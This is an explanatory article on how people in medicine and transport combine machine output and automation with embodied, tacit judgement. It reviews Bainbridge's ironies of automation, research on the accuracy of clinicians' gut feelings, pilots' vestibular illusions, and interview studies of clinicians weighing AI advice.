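# Human-in-the-loop decisions and embodied judgement in medicine and transport

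## What do "human in the loop" and "embodied judgement" mean?

In medicine and transport, people increasingly act on information and advice from machines, or supervise machines that act for them. A human is in the loop when a person must make, approve or be able to stop a decision that a machine contributes to. A doctor who accepts or rejects a suggested drug dose is in the loop, and so is a pilot who can disconnect an autopilot. These people also use embodied judgement, which draws on trained senses, touch, movement and bodily feeling as well as explicit reasoning. Their embodied judgement usually matches the machine's output, and difficulty arises when the two conflict.

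Suppose a patient on a surgical ward has a normal pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level on the monitor, but is grey and clammy and answers questions a little more slowly than he did at the start of the nurse's shift. The nurse calls the doctor. She has good reason not to rely on the readings alone, because a patient who is losing blood can maintain his blood pressure for some time before it falls.

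A pilot turning in cloud cannot see the horizon. The inner ear responds to changes in rotation, so in a long, steady turn the feeling of turning fades. When the pilot levels the wings, the inner ear produces a feeling of turning the other way, and with it an urge to bank again. The instruments show level flight, and the pilot must trust them over a feeling at least as vivid as the nurse's unease. The strength of a feeling is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust, which depends on the task and the sense involved.

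### Decision support and control automation

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different divisions of labour. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action.

| Function | Example from medicine | Example from transport |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A sensor on a fingertip measures oxygen in the blood | A ship's radar detects other vessels in fog |
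| Analysing information | Software combines pulse, breathing and other signs into an early-warning score | A computer works out how close another vessel will pass |
| Deciding | A program recommends an insulin dose | A collision-avoidance system instructs an airline pilot to climb |
| Acting | An insulin pump changes the dose by itself | An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude |

Decision support, such as the early-warning score or the instruction to climb, gives a recommendation, score or alert and leaves the action to a person. Control automation, such as the self-adjusting pump or the autopilot, carries out the action itself while a person supervises. The same function can be handled either way. When the collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb, the pilot flies the climb on most airliners, but the autopilot can fly it on some Airbus models.

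The distinction matters because the person can fail in different ways. Bad decision support does harm only if someone acts on it, so the danger is that they accept wrong advice or dismiss good advice. When control automation is faulty, someone has to notice and step in to prevent harm, and they may notice too late.

The extent of automation matters as well as its kind. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels, which Parasuraman and colleagues later built on. It runs from a machine that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. At the middle levels, the machine may suggest a single option, act only if the person approves, or act unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Approval and veto both keep a human in the loop, but a distracted person delays the action when approval is required and lets it through when only a veto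 can stop it.

Once the machine acts, the person's job is to supervise it. According to an account from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), this means planning, programming the system, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening where necessary and learning from experience. Very little of this resembles the work the supervisor did by hand.

These schemes classify what a machine does, but they are less reliable for predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where predictions often differ from real-life observations.

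### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A nurse who is asked why she called the doctor may say only that the patient "looked wrong". Her judgement draws on tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The classic account of it comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills such as cycling. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to say how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of balance.

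Polanyi explained it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as a face or a ball in flight, by relying on many particulars, which we know only through what they contribute to the whole. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and anyone who attended only to the separate movements of a skill would be unable to perform it.

Tools fit the same pattern. A blindfolded person who is new to feeling their way with a stick notices it jerk against their palm, but with practice they start to sense the objects at its far end. Polanyi made the same point about using a probe to explore a cavity, and it also applies to a surgeon's instrument or a driver's steering wheel. Polanyi's main medical example is percussion, in which a doctor taps the body and judges what lies beneath by touch and sound. He argued that textbook lists of symptoms are useless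 to students until they have learnt to apply them at the bedside.

Polanyi argued that instruction always leaves a gap, which the pupil closes by trying until something works. He therefore did not accept that skills must be expressible in words because teachers can pass them on. He agreed that analysis can identify some of the components of a skill and that this may help in training, but he claimed that the components do not add up to the skill until somebody has found the knack of coordinating them.

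He also had evidence from an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, yet they named the wrong syllables when asked. This is a small laboratory effect, and the setting was very different from a hospital ward, but it shows that a person can discriminate correctly and explain the discrimination wrongly. A nurse's poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that she has misjudged the patient.

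The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described how such skill develops in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. They identified five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number the instructor named. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans around it. A proficient driver senses that the car is entering a bend too fast, then works out what to do. An expert feels the excess speed and eases off without weighing alternatives.

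The Dreyfus account is contentious because it denies that experts simply apply the novice's rules faster. On a rival view, experts respond quickly by following compressed rules, which a patient enough analyst could recover and program. On both views, expertise depends on long practice on real cases with feedback, so a machine that takes over the routine cases in a human-in-the-loop system also takes away the practice those cases provide.

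Experienced doctors describe their own work in similar terms. *Discovering clinical phronesis* (Boudreau, Wykretowicz and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed interviews with eleven physicians who had practised for 13 to 40 years after training and whose peers respected them for clinical excellence. (Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.) One of the five themes it identified was embodied perceptions, such as intuitions and gut feelings. Because the study relied on admired doctors' accounts of their own experience, it shows that good clinicians report gut feelings but could not measure how often those feelings were right.

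### What changes when the work moves to a screen

The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff studied what happens to this kind of knowledge when a computer comes between workers and the thing they work on. In early fieldwork, reported in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981), she found that employees in several occupations complained that they could no longer see what happened to their work or touch it. Her examples included nurses who monitored patient information from terminals instead of visiting the patients. At one bank, branch staff kept writing paper tickets after the new system had made them unnecessary. "You need something you can put your hands on", their manager explained. "How else can we be sure the system is correct?"

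The strongest argument for keeping the senses involved is Zuboff's observation that people find it hard to challenge a system's information when they have no independent experience to check it against. A nurse who has only the monitor to go on has no basis for doubting it, so her right to override it, that is, to act against its output, is only formal.

Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* extended the research to paper mills, where operators had judged the pulp by its look, feel and smell. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, relates that when control moved to screens, the operators had to stop checking the pulp first-hand and watch a computer instead. The work became cleaner and safer. Some operators now depended on a machine they distrusted, while others learned to rely on it completely.

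Zuboff saw gains as well as losses in this change. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* reconstructs her theory, using independent readers who coded her book line by line. In her terms, information technology can "automate" by doing the task and "informate" by recording data about the work from which people can learn. To learn from those data, workers need what she called intellective skills: abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator who acquires them may understand the plant better than before. Zuboff's book rests on observation and interviews, so it is good evidence of how the change felt and how people adapted to it, but much weaker evidence of whether they ran the mills better or worse.

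### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned similar worries into an argument about safety. The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

She starts with how designers divide up the work. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Automation removes the easy parts of the job, and the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

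People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments published by Norman Mackworth in 1950 for the finding that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *"Vigilance" Discussed by ASA Panel* reports that the psychologist Joel Warm explained this "vigilance decrement" to anaesthetists, who watch mostly normal vital signs. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

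Even an alert supervisor may not notice a fault, because an automatic controller can hide it by correcting for it until it has grown beyond control. And if designers installed a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

Meanwhile, operators lose the skill they need for a takeover, when a person resumes control from an automated system. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, experienced operators start to perform like inexperienced ones, because fine control of timing and force deteriorates first. They also forget what they know, since recall depends on frequent use.

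At that moment, the operator lacks a current picture of the process as well as skill. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must step in within seconds has had no such preparation. Human-factors researchers describe supervisors as "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the system is doing and so are slow to step in. Yet a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong and unusual actions are needed, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average just when the arrangement makes that least likely.

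Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day were supervised by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills". Later operators would never have worked by hand. She concluded with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

In 1983, laboratory research supported the claims about the limits of attention and the contrast between experienced and inexperienced control, but the generational claim was a prediction. Bainbridge herself noted limits to the argument. Operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice. An aircraft in flight needs a skilled operator who can rescue it, but a plant that can be shut down at low cost does not. She also cited simulator work by Ephrath and Young in which people did better with manual control of a single loop but better with an autopilot in the complex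 environment of a cockpit, so automation can help when the workload is high.

She applied the same reasoning to decision support. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. In another study she cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

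Later writers have largely agreed with this argument. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked at three fields that depend on critical technology and found that ironies persisted. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in the *Automation* part of a design standard, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, reasoning that nobody can stay aware of a system passively.

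### Four ways for the arrangement to fail

The failures that Bainbridge and Zuboff described now have settled names.

- Over-reliance is following a machine when it is wrong.
- Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a machine when it is right.
- Deskilling is the loss of a skill once held, through disuse after a machine takes over part of the task.
- Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training.

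Discussions of medical AI often conflate two kinds of account that Germenis (2026) separates in *Ontological deskilling*. In one, a doctor's skill fades from lack of practice. In the other, a misleading prompt distorts a judgement that the doctor would otherwise have got right. The difference affects how a hospital or an airline should test its staff. A doctor who follows a wrong prompt may still read the scan correctly alone, while one whose skill has faded will look competent as long as the machine is right. A test without the machine therefore reveals lost skill but misses over-reliance, and a test with a machine that never errs misses both.

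## How reliable is judgement that rests on the senses?

Engineers check an instrument by comparing its readings with a trusted reference. Researchers can check a nurse's worry or a pilot's sense of being level in the same way, by recording the feeling at the time and comparing it with what later turns out to be true. The results vary widely between tasks, and the most useful explanation comes from two psychologists who had expected to disagree.

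### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein studied fireground commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it. Daniel Kahneman spent his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein reported that they agreed on most of the important questions.

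Kahneman and Klein (2009) adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. An intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person has practised there for a long time with quick, clear feedback. The person need not be able to name the cues, which fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge.

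Nurses in neonatal intensive care come close to meeting both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe work by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter with nurses who could detect a life-threatening infection in a baby before blood tests turned positive, but who at first could not explain how. By questioning them about particular cases, the researchers identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became part of a course for new nurses. The interviews are evidence that the cues exist, but they do not measure accuracy, because remembered cases cannot show how often the nurses suspected an infection that never came.

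Feedback can also mislead people about how good their judgement is. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

The physician could not tell from how his hunches felt that they were bad. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together rather than how good it is, so people can feel very sure when flimsy evidence all points one way. They advise asking what there was to learn from and whether the person had the chance to learn it. The answer can differ between tasks for the same person. When the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop real expertise, he listed nurses and physicians among both the successes and the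 failures.

Formulas tend to do better than people where cues exist but are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula did better than the clinicians in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Much of the formula's advantage comes from giving the same answer to the same case every time, which people often do not do.

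### Gut feeling about sick children

A GP who has to spot serious infection in a child is worse placed than the neonatal nurse, because the illness is rare. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) covered 3,890 children who came to primary care in Flanders with an acute illness, of whom only 21, about one in 185, went into hospital with a serious infection. Van den Bruel also points out, in the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*, that vaccination has made these infections rarer, so doctors get less experience of them.

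At the end of each consultation, the doctors recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness. They separately recorded any gut feeling, which the researchers defined as an intuition that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. The doctors judged the illness not to be serious in 3,369 children, six of whom had a serious infection.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change a doctor's mind. It divides the share of people with the condition who show the sign by the share of people without the condition who show it. The doctors had a gut feeling about two of the six children with a serious infection (33%) and 44 of the other 3,363 (1.3%), which gives a ratio of 25.5 before the shares are rounded. The odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560, before the feeling was taken into account. Multiplying them by 25.5 gives odds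 of about 1 to 22, a probability of just over 4%.

A likelihood ratio above 10 is usually considered strong evidence in diagnosis. Even so, 44 of the 46 alarms were false, and the doctors had no feeling that something was wrong with four of the six infected children. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

Van den Bruel and colleagues partly traced where doctors' gut feeling came from. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and a history of convulsions all made the feeling more likely. If the parents were concerned that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, the odds of a gut feeling rose about 36-fold. The doctor's feeling therefore partly reflected the parents' judgement, formed over years of watching one child. All the recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation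 in gut feeling.

English results are much less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) analysed 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection, assessed by 518 GPs and nurse practitioners. The clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong with 20% of the children, compared with 3% in Flanders. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.8% of the children who had prompted a gut feeling and 0.7% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. After adjusting for signs such as wheeze and recession (the drawing-in of the chest with each breath), the researchers could no longer detect a link between gut feeling and admission (odds ratio 1.11, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89). The clinicians still acted on the feeling, prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of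 those who did not.

The Flemish figure looks like a best case, although some of the gap comes from definitions. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that their clinicians took "something is wrong" to mean only that the child was ill. When they tried a definition closer to the Flemish one, counting only children who prompted a gut feeling despite a low severity score, they again found no link with admission. The confidence interval for that result is wide, but it excludes an effect as large as the one in Flanders. However, admission for any respiratory infection is a looser outcome than a confirmed serious infection. Early treatment may also have kept some children out of hospital, although the researchers doubt that antibiotics did much of this.

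Experience did not clearly help in Flanders or England. Senior doctors in Flanders had gut feelings less often than their juniors, and theirs were no more accurate. In England, more experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often. Turnbull and colleagues think the quality of feedback matters as much as years of experience, and a GP who sends a child home may never learn how the illness went. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, a 2019 study of children with fever, found that alarm was of limited value, especially from trainees, but that reassurance did predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

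### Gut feeling about cancer

The evidence on cancer is more consistent. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (odds ratio 4.24, confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). In the Norwegian study among them, 58 of the 1,515 patients who had prompted a suspicion (3.8%) had cancer, compared with 24 of the 3,854 who had not (0.6%).

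Some of that difference may arise because doctors find more cancer in people they investigate. The Norwegian GPs arranged investigations for about 90% of the patients they suspected of having cancer and 31% of the others.

The GPs said that they reacted to weight loss, a change of colour, or a patient who sat or spoke differently from usual. Most of these cues depend on having met the patient before. Experience seems to improve this kind of gut feeling. In a Dutch study, 43% of the patients whom GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred on a gut feeling were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. Feedback may be part of the explanation, because GPs usually hear back from the specialist after a referral. One GP in the review described gut feeling as a sum of things that included the patients "referred and received feedback about".

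In Spain, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 GPs to record their feelings about 1,487 patients, each with a new complaint. The GPs felt a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations. They had felt it for 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months, and for 21% of those who were not. Only nine patients had been diagnosed with cancer after six months, so the result mostly concerns other diseases.

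### Nurses' worry

Ward nurses have better conditions for learning than GPs, because they watch the same patient for hours and often see what happens next. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards of an American teaching hospital to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever their worry changed. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. For a score of 4, the likelihood ratio for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 40.4 (confidence interval 27.1 to 60.1). For scores of 3 and 4 combined, the ratio was 17.8.

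| Source | Feeling | Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Risk in the whole group | Risk after the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | Gut feeling despite a reassuring assessment of a child | Serious infection | 25.5 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | Gut feeling about a child with a cough | Hospital admission within 30 days | 1.9 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | GP's sense of alarm about an adult | Cancer or other serious disease within two months | 2.8 | 4.6% | 12% |
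| Romero-Brufau and colleagues | Nurse's worry score of 3 or 4 | Intensive care within 24 hours | 17.8 | 0.15% | 2.6% |

The Spanish GPs' alarm was much weaker evidence than the nurses' worry, but the patients who prompted it were at higher risk, because serious disease was about 30 times as common in the Spanish group. When an outcome is very rare, even an excellent warning sign produces mostly false alarms.

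The study's design probably makes the nurses' judgement look more accurate than it is. When their worry rose to 3 or 4 during a shift, they called a doctor or other clinician in at least 97% of cases, so the worry helped to bring about the transfers it predicted. They could also see the vital signs, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept that they cannot separate intuition from conscious analysis. A second check in the same study avoids part of this problem. Reviewers who did not know the scores looked at 492 episodes that the nurses had flagged and agreed in 77% of cases that the patient was deteriorating. Agreement was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the rest, as one would expect if practice with feedback builds the skill.

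Several groups have studied what nurses' worry is based on. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 articles and concluded that knowing the patient was fundamental, because it gives the nurse a baseline for noticing changes in behaviour or appearance. The earlier review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* lists 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry, which nurses often described before the vital signs changed. All of that review's evidence was retrospective, so a nurse who knew that a patient had collapsed may have remembered being more worried than she was.

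### How far examiners agree on physical signs

A score is of limited use if two people assessing the same patient give different ones. In the American study, a senior nurse independently scored 611 of the patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because nurses gave about 98% of patients a score of 0 or 1 at the start of a shift. Two people who gave low scores at that rate without seeing the patients would agree about 96% of the time. The patients with two scores may have been sicker than average, which would make the agreement more meaningful.

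Statisticians use kappa to correct for agreement that would occur by chance. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *The accuracy of physical examination to detect abdominal aortic aneurysm* (2000), Fink, Lederle and colleagues had pairs of doctors feel the abdomens of 200 people for an aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery, which ultrasound had already confirmed or ruled out. The doctors in a pair agreed 77% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so kappa was 26 divided by 49, or 0.53. The doctors found 68% of the aneurysms, and they did better with the largest, which matter most, and with slimmer patients.

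Listening to the chest gives similar results. In *Reliability of eliciting physical signs in examination of the chest* (Spiteri, Cook and Clarke, 1988), 24 physicians examined patients with well-defined signs and agreed on them only about 55% of the time. Crackles were the strongest single predictor of a gut feeling in Turnbull's study, so some of the stethoscope's unreliability carries over to the gut feeling.

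People can still get real information through their senses that monitors don't record, though they make many errors in interpreting it. *Putting the pieces together* (Rönnberg, Brulin and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with Swedish anaesthetists about removing a patient's breathing tube. One preferred to do it in person to "feel it in your hands". No monitor records the resistance felt in the hands, a parent's alarm or a change in the way a patient sits.

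### How the inner ear misleads a pilot

Different doctors often make different mistakes, so a second examiner or a scan can catch errors like these. In flight without a visible horizon, however, healthy pilots all tend to have the same false sensations, so a second pilot's inner ear offers no independent check.

The sense of turning comes from three fluid-filled loops in each ear, the semicircular canals. When the head begins to turn, the fluid lags behind the canal and bends a soft flap across it, and nerve cells at the flap's base signal rotation. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the flap springs back and the signal fades, typically within about 20 seconds. When the turn stops, the fluid keeps moving and bends the flap the other way, which is why a pilot who levels the wings after a long, steady turn can feel a false turn in the opposite direction. A pilot who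 drifts into a bank slowly enough may feel nothing at any stage.

The rest of the body does not correct the mistake, because in a balanced turn the combined force of gravity and the turn presses the pilot straight down into the seat, as in level flight.

The pilot loses control by making corrections that seem sensible. Suppose the aircraft slips into a gentle left bank in cloud. Some of the wings' lift now points sideways, so less of it holds the aircraft up, and the aircraft descends and gathers speed. The pilot notices the falling altitude, feels level and pulls back on the controls, which would be right in a straight descent. In a bank, pulling back mainly tightens the turn, and the descent steepens into what pilots call a graveyard spiral. The pilot has to level the wings first, but doing so brings on the false sensation of turning. Returning to the left bank makes that sensation go away,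 so the mistake feels like the right correction, much as events on the typhoid physician's ward seemed to confirm his mistake.

In 1954, researchers at the University of Illinois blocked the outside view of 20 pilots who had no training in instrument flying. All 20 lost control, after about three minutes on average.

Acceleration causes a different error. The otoliths, other organs in the inner ear, contain tiny crystals that shift when the head tilts. The crystals shift in the same way when the body accelerates, so their signals alone do not separate tilt from acceleration. If an aircraft gains speed at 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of the pull of gravity, the combined force on the pilot swings back by about 11 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 2 divided by 9.8). In darkness the pilot feels the nose rise by that much. Pushing the nose down in response adds speed, which sustains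 the illusion.

The danger is greatest when a crew abandons a landing at night and applies full power over dark ground or water. In August 2000, a Gulf Air Airbus crashed into the sea off Bahrain in this way, killing all 143 people on board. Investigators concluded that the captain had probably experienced this illusion.

A pilot's feeling of flying level during a long, steady turn fails Kahneman and Klein's test for reliable intuition because the cue is missing. Such a turn leaves the inner ear in the same state as level flight, so practice cannot teach a pilot to tell the two apart by feel. Training can only teach pilots to expect the false sensation and fly by the instruments.

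### Looking out for other aircraft

Sight saves pilots from these illusions, but it has limits when they are looking for another aircraft. If two aircraft are on a straight collision course at constant speeds, each stays at the same point in the other's windscreen, without the movement that best catches the eye.

An aircraft on a collision course looks small to the other pilot until very late. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see an aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get their own aircraft to respond. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each are about 1.5 kilometres apart 12.5 seconds before they collide. At that distance, an 11-metre wingspan covers about 0.4 degrees, less than the width of the full moon.

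Pilots often fail to see other aircraft. In *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (1991), John Andrews of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported flights in which another aircraft crossed the path of pilots who did not know to expect it, and they saw it in 36 of 64 encounters. Lincoln Laboratory's tests suggested that one second of search after an alert telling the pilot where to look was about as effective as eight seconds without one. Everyday flying does little to improve the skill. A pilot who overlooks an aircraft that passes safely usually never finds out, so he or she doesn't get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, and can mistake years without a collision for proof of a good look-out.

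An alert does not guarantee that the pilot finds the right aircraft. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Washington's Reagan airport. All 67 people on board died. Nearly two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was still miles away in a night sky with other traffic and city lights. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots take responsibility for keeping clear by eye. The controller approved. Less than half a minute before the impact, the controller asked whether they had the jet in sight, and the crew again said that they could see the traffic.

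The controller could not check which lights the crew were looking at. When the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded its investigation in January 2026, it placed much of the blame on a helicopter route that ran too close to the runway's approach path. It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation without allowing for the limits of what pilots can see.

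## How do clinicians combine a machine's advice with what they see, hear and feel?

A nurse who feels uneasy about a patient also has a monitor and, increasingly, a risk score to consider. Most of what researchers know about how clinicians combine these comes from watching or interviewing them. In these studies, clinicians commonly check a machine's output against the patient, look for another observation that might settle the question, discount the output, or defer to it. Their choice depends heavily on whether they have anything to check it against.

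### Checking the output against the patient

In *Redefining intelligence* (2025), the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst reports on her fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, which began in 2021. In one Dutch hospital, she sat beside a dermatologist as he used software that estimates, from a photograph, the risk that a mole is cancerous. The software's developers had told her that its numbers and colours gave doctors clear guidance, so she asked him what percentage meant that he should remove a mole. He replied that it did not work that way, and that an extremely high score led him to start investigating whether the alarm was valid.

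When a high score came up, one clinician narrowed his eyes, shook his head and enlarged the photograph. He said something was off, though he could not explain exactly why, and he wanted to see the patient in person before doing anything.

He had some reason to be cautious. The dermatologists knew from pilot studies that the software rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms, so a low score deserved more trust than a high one. An examination also provides evidence that the photograph lacks, because the dermatologist can tilt the light, feel the mole, compare it with the patient's other moles and ask whether it has changed. His hunch did not have to be accurate for the examination to be sensible, because he used it only to decide to gather more evidence. If he had used it to dismiss the score, a mistake could have meant a missed cancer.

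Home-care nurses also worry about what a photograph leaves out. Karnehed, Larsson and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare*, interviewed 14 nurses from two municipalities on Sweden's west coast in 2023. The nurses described pressing the skin around a wound to feel how hard it was and whether the tissue underneath had broken down. One said the skin might sink under her fingers even though the surface looked fine. Another said the film over a wound could look yellow in a picture when it was really grey-green, and that she could sometimes recognise a *Pseudomonas* infection by the smell and a green shimmer.

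These limits come from the photograph, so better image-recognition software would not remove them. A nurse examining the wound in person can compare the software's label with what she feels and smells. The nurses wanted a similar arrangement, in which the software could suggest, for instance, a venous ulcer (one caused by poor circulation in the leg veins) and they would make the judgement.

Most of the 14 nurses had little or no experience of AI, so they were describing what they expected. The study also did not test how often their judgements by touch and smell were right. Only one had taken a dedicated university course in wound care, and Karnehed and colleagues cite research showing that home-care nurses often know too little about wounds. Although nurses notice some things that sensors miss, the paper also cites software that detects pressure ulcers early from moisture in the skin, which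 a nurse cannot see.

Nurses who cannot be in the room have found partial substitutes. Van Voorst builds on a 2010 study by Jeannette Pols, who observed Dutch nurses monitoring chronically ill patients from a distance. On a home visit, a nurse might notice six days' dirty dishes or smell that a patient had not washed. A webcam conveys much less. The nurses had feared that the equipment would lead to neglect, but they responded to its limits by contacting patients more often and stepping in sooner when the data raised doubts.

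### Looking for another observation

A clinician who is already at the bedside can look for a further sign. Removing a breathing tube at the end of an operation is an example that involves no AI. If the anaesthetist removes it too early, the patient may not breathe well enough or may choke. Rönnberg and colleagues held six focus groups with 20 nurse anaesthetists in 2014 and interviewed 17 anaesthetists individually in 2017.

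Both groups described watching heart rate, blood pressure and the curve of exhaled carbon dioxide on the monitor while also looking at the patient's eyes, skin colour, breathing pattern and movements. They knew which signs should return after they reduced the drugs, so a missing sign was also informative. One anaesthetist recalled looking only at the monitors at first, for fear of missing something, and later treating them as a complement to clinical skill.

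The setting affected how well they could do this. Nurses described noise, chatter and pressure to finish when they wanted to wait for the right moment. The anaesthetists, who often came in only when the tube was removed, said they had to trust the nurse who had been there throughout. Rönnberg and colleagues did not observe anyone at work, and people asked to recall memorable cases may describe a more orderly process than the one they followed.

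Intensive-care doctors sometimes learn more about a patient by starting treatment. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own tissues. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and doctors may later need diuretics to remove it. Guidelines leave much of this treatment to doctors' judgement.

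Two of the researchers first joined six care teams on their morning rounds in four US hospitals and interviewed staff afterwards. Each team saw about five to ten patients in two hours. To judge whether a patient would benefit from more fluid, the teams used physical examination, ultrasound and a test in which they raised the patient's legs to send blood back towards the heart. They often gave a small amount of fluid and watched what happened since, as one clinician put it, "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

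The researchers then asked 25 fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) to think aloud over Zoom for 30 to 45 minutes while they planned treatment for four patients from hospital records. For three of the patients, each doctor saw AI information drawn from the 100 most similar past cases, such as the predicted risk of death, the treatments other doctors had chosen or a recommended plan.

Merely mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI. Nine of the 12 chose them. For another patient, the AI flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to give less fluid, but the notes also said that a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. The flag prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to search for other signs,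 which led them to conclude that the patient could take more fluid and to treat more boldly. None of the six doctors without AI gave more than a litre.

Doctors seldom adopted an AI plan that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after finding their own reason for it. More often they modified the plan. When the AI recommended adding a second vasopressor, several preferred to give fluid first and add the drug only if the fluid failed. Others said they wanted to form their own impression before seeing any AI output.

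Only five or six doctors saw a given screen for a given patient. They could not touch the patients, so the study cannot show how a doctor would weigh a recommendation against a patient's cold hands or a change in alertness. Because experts disagree about the right treatment in such cases, the researchers could trace how the AI changed a decision but could not tell whether it had improved it.

### Discounting and deferring

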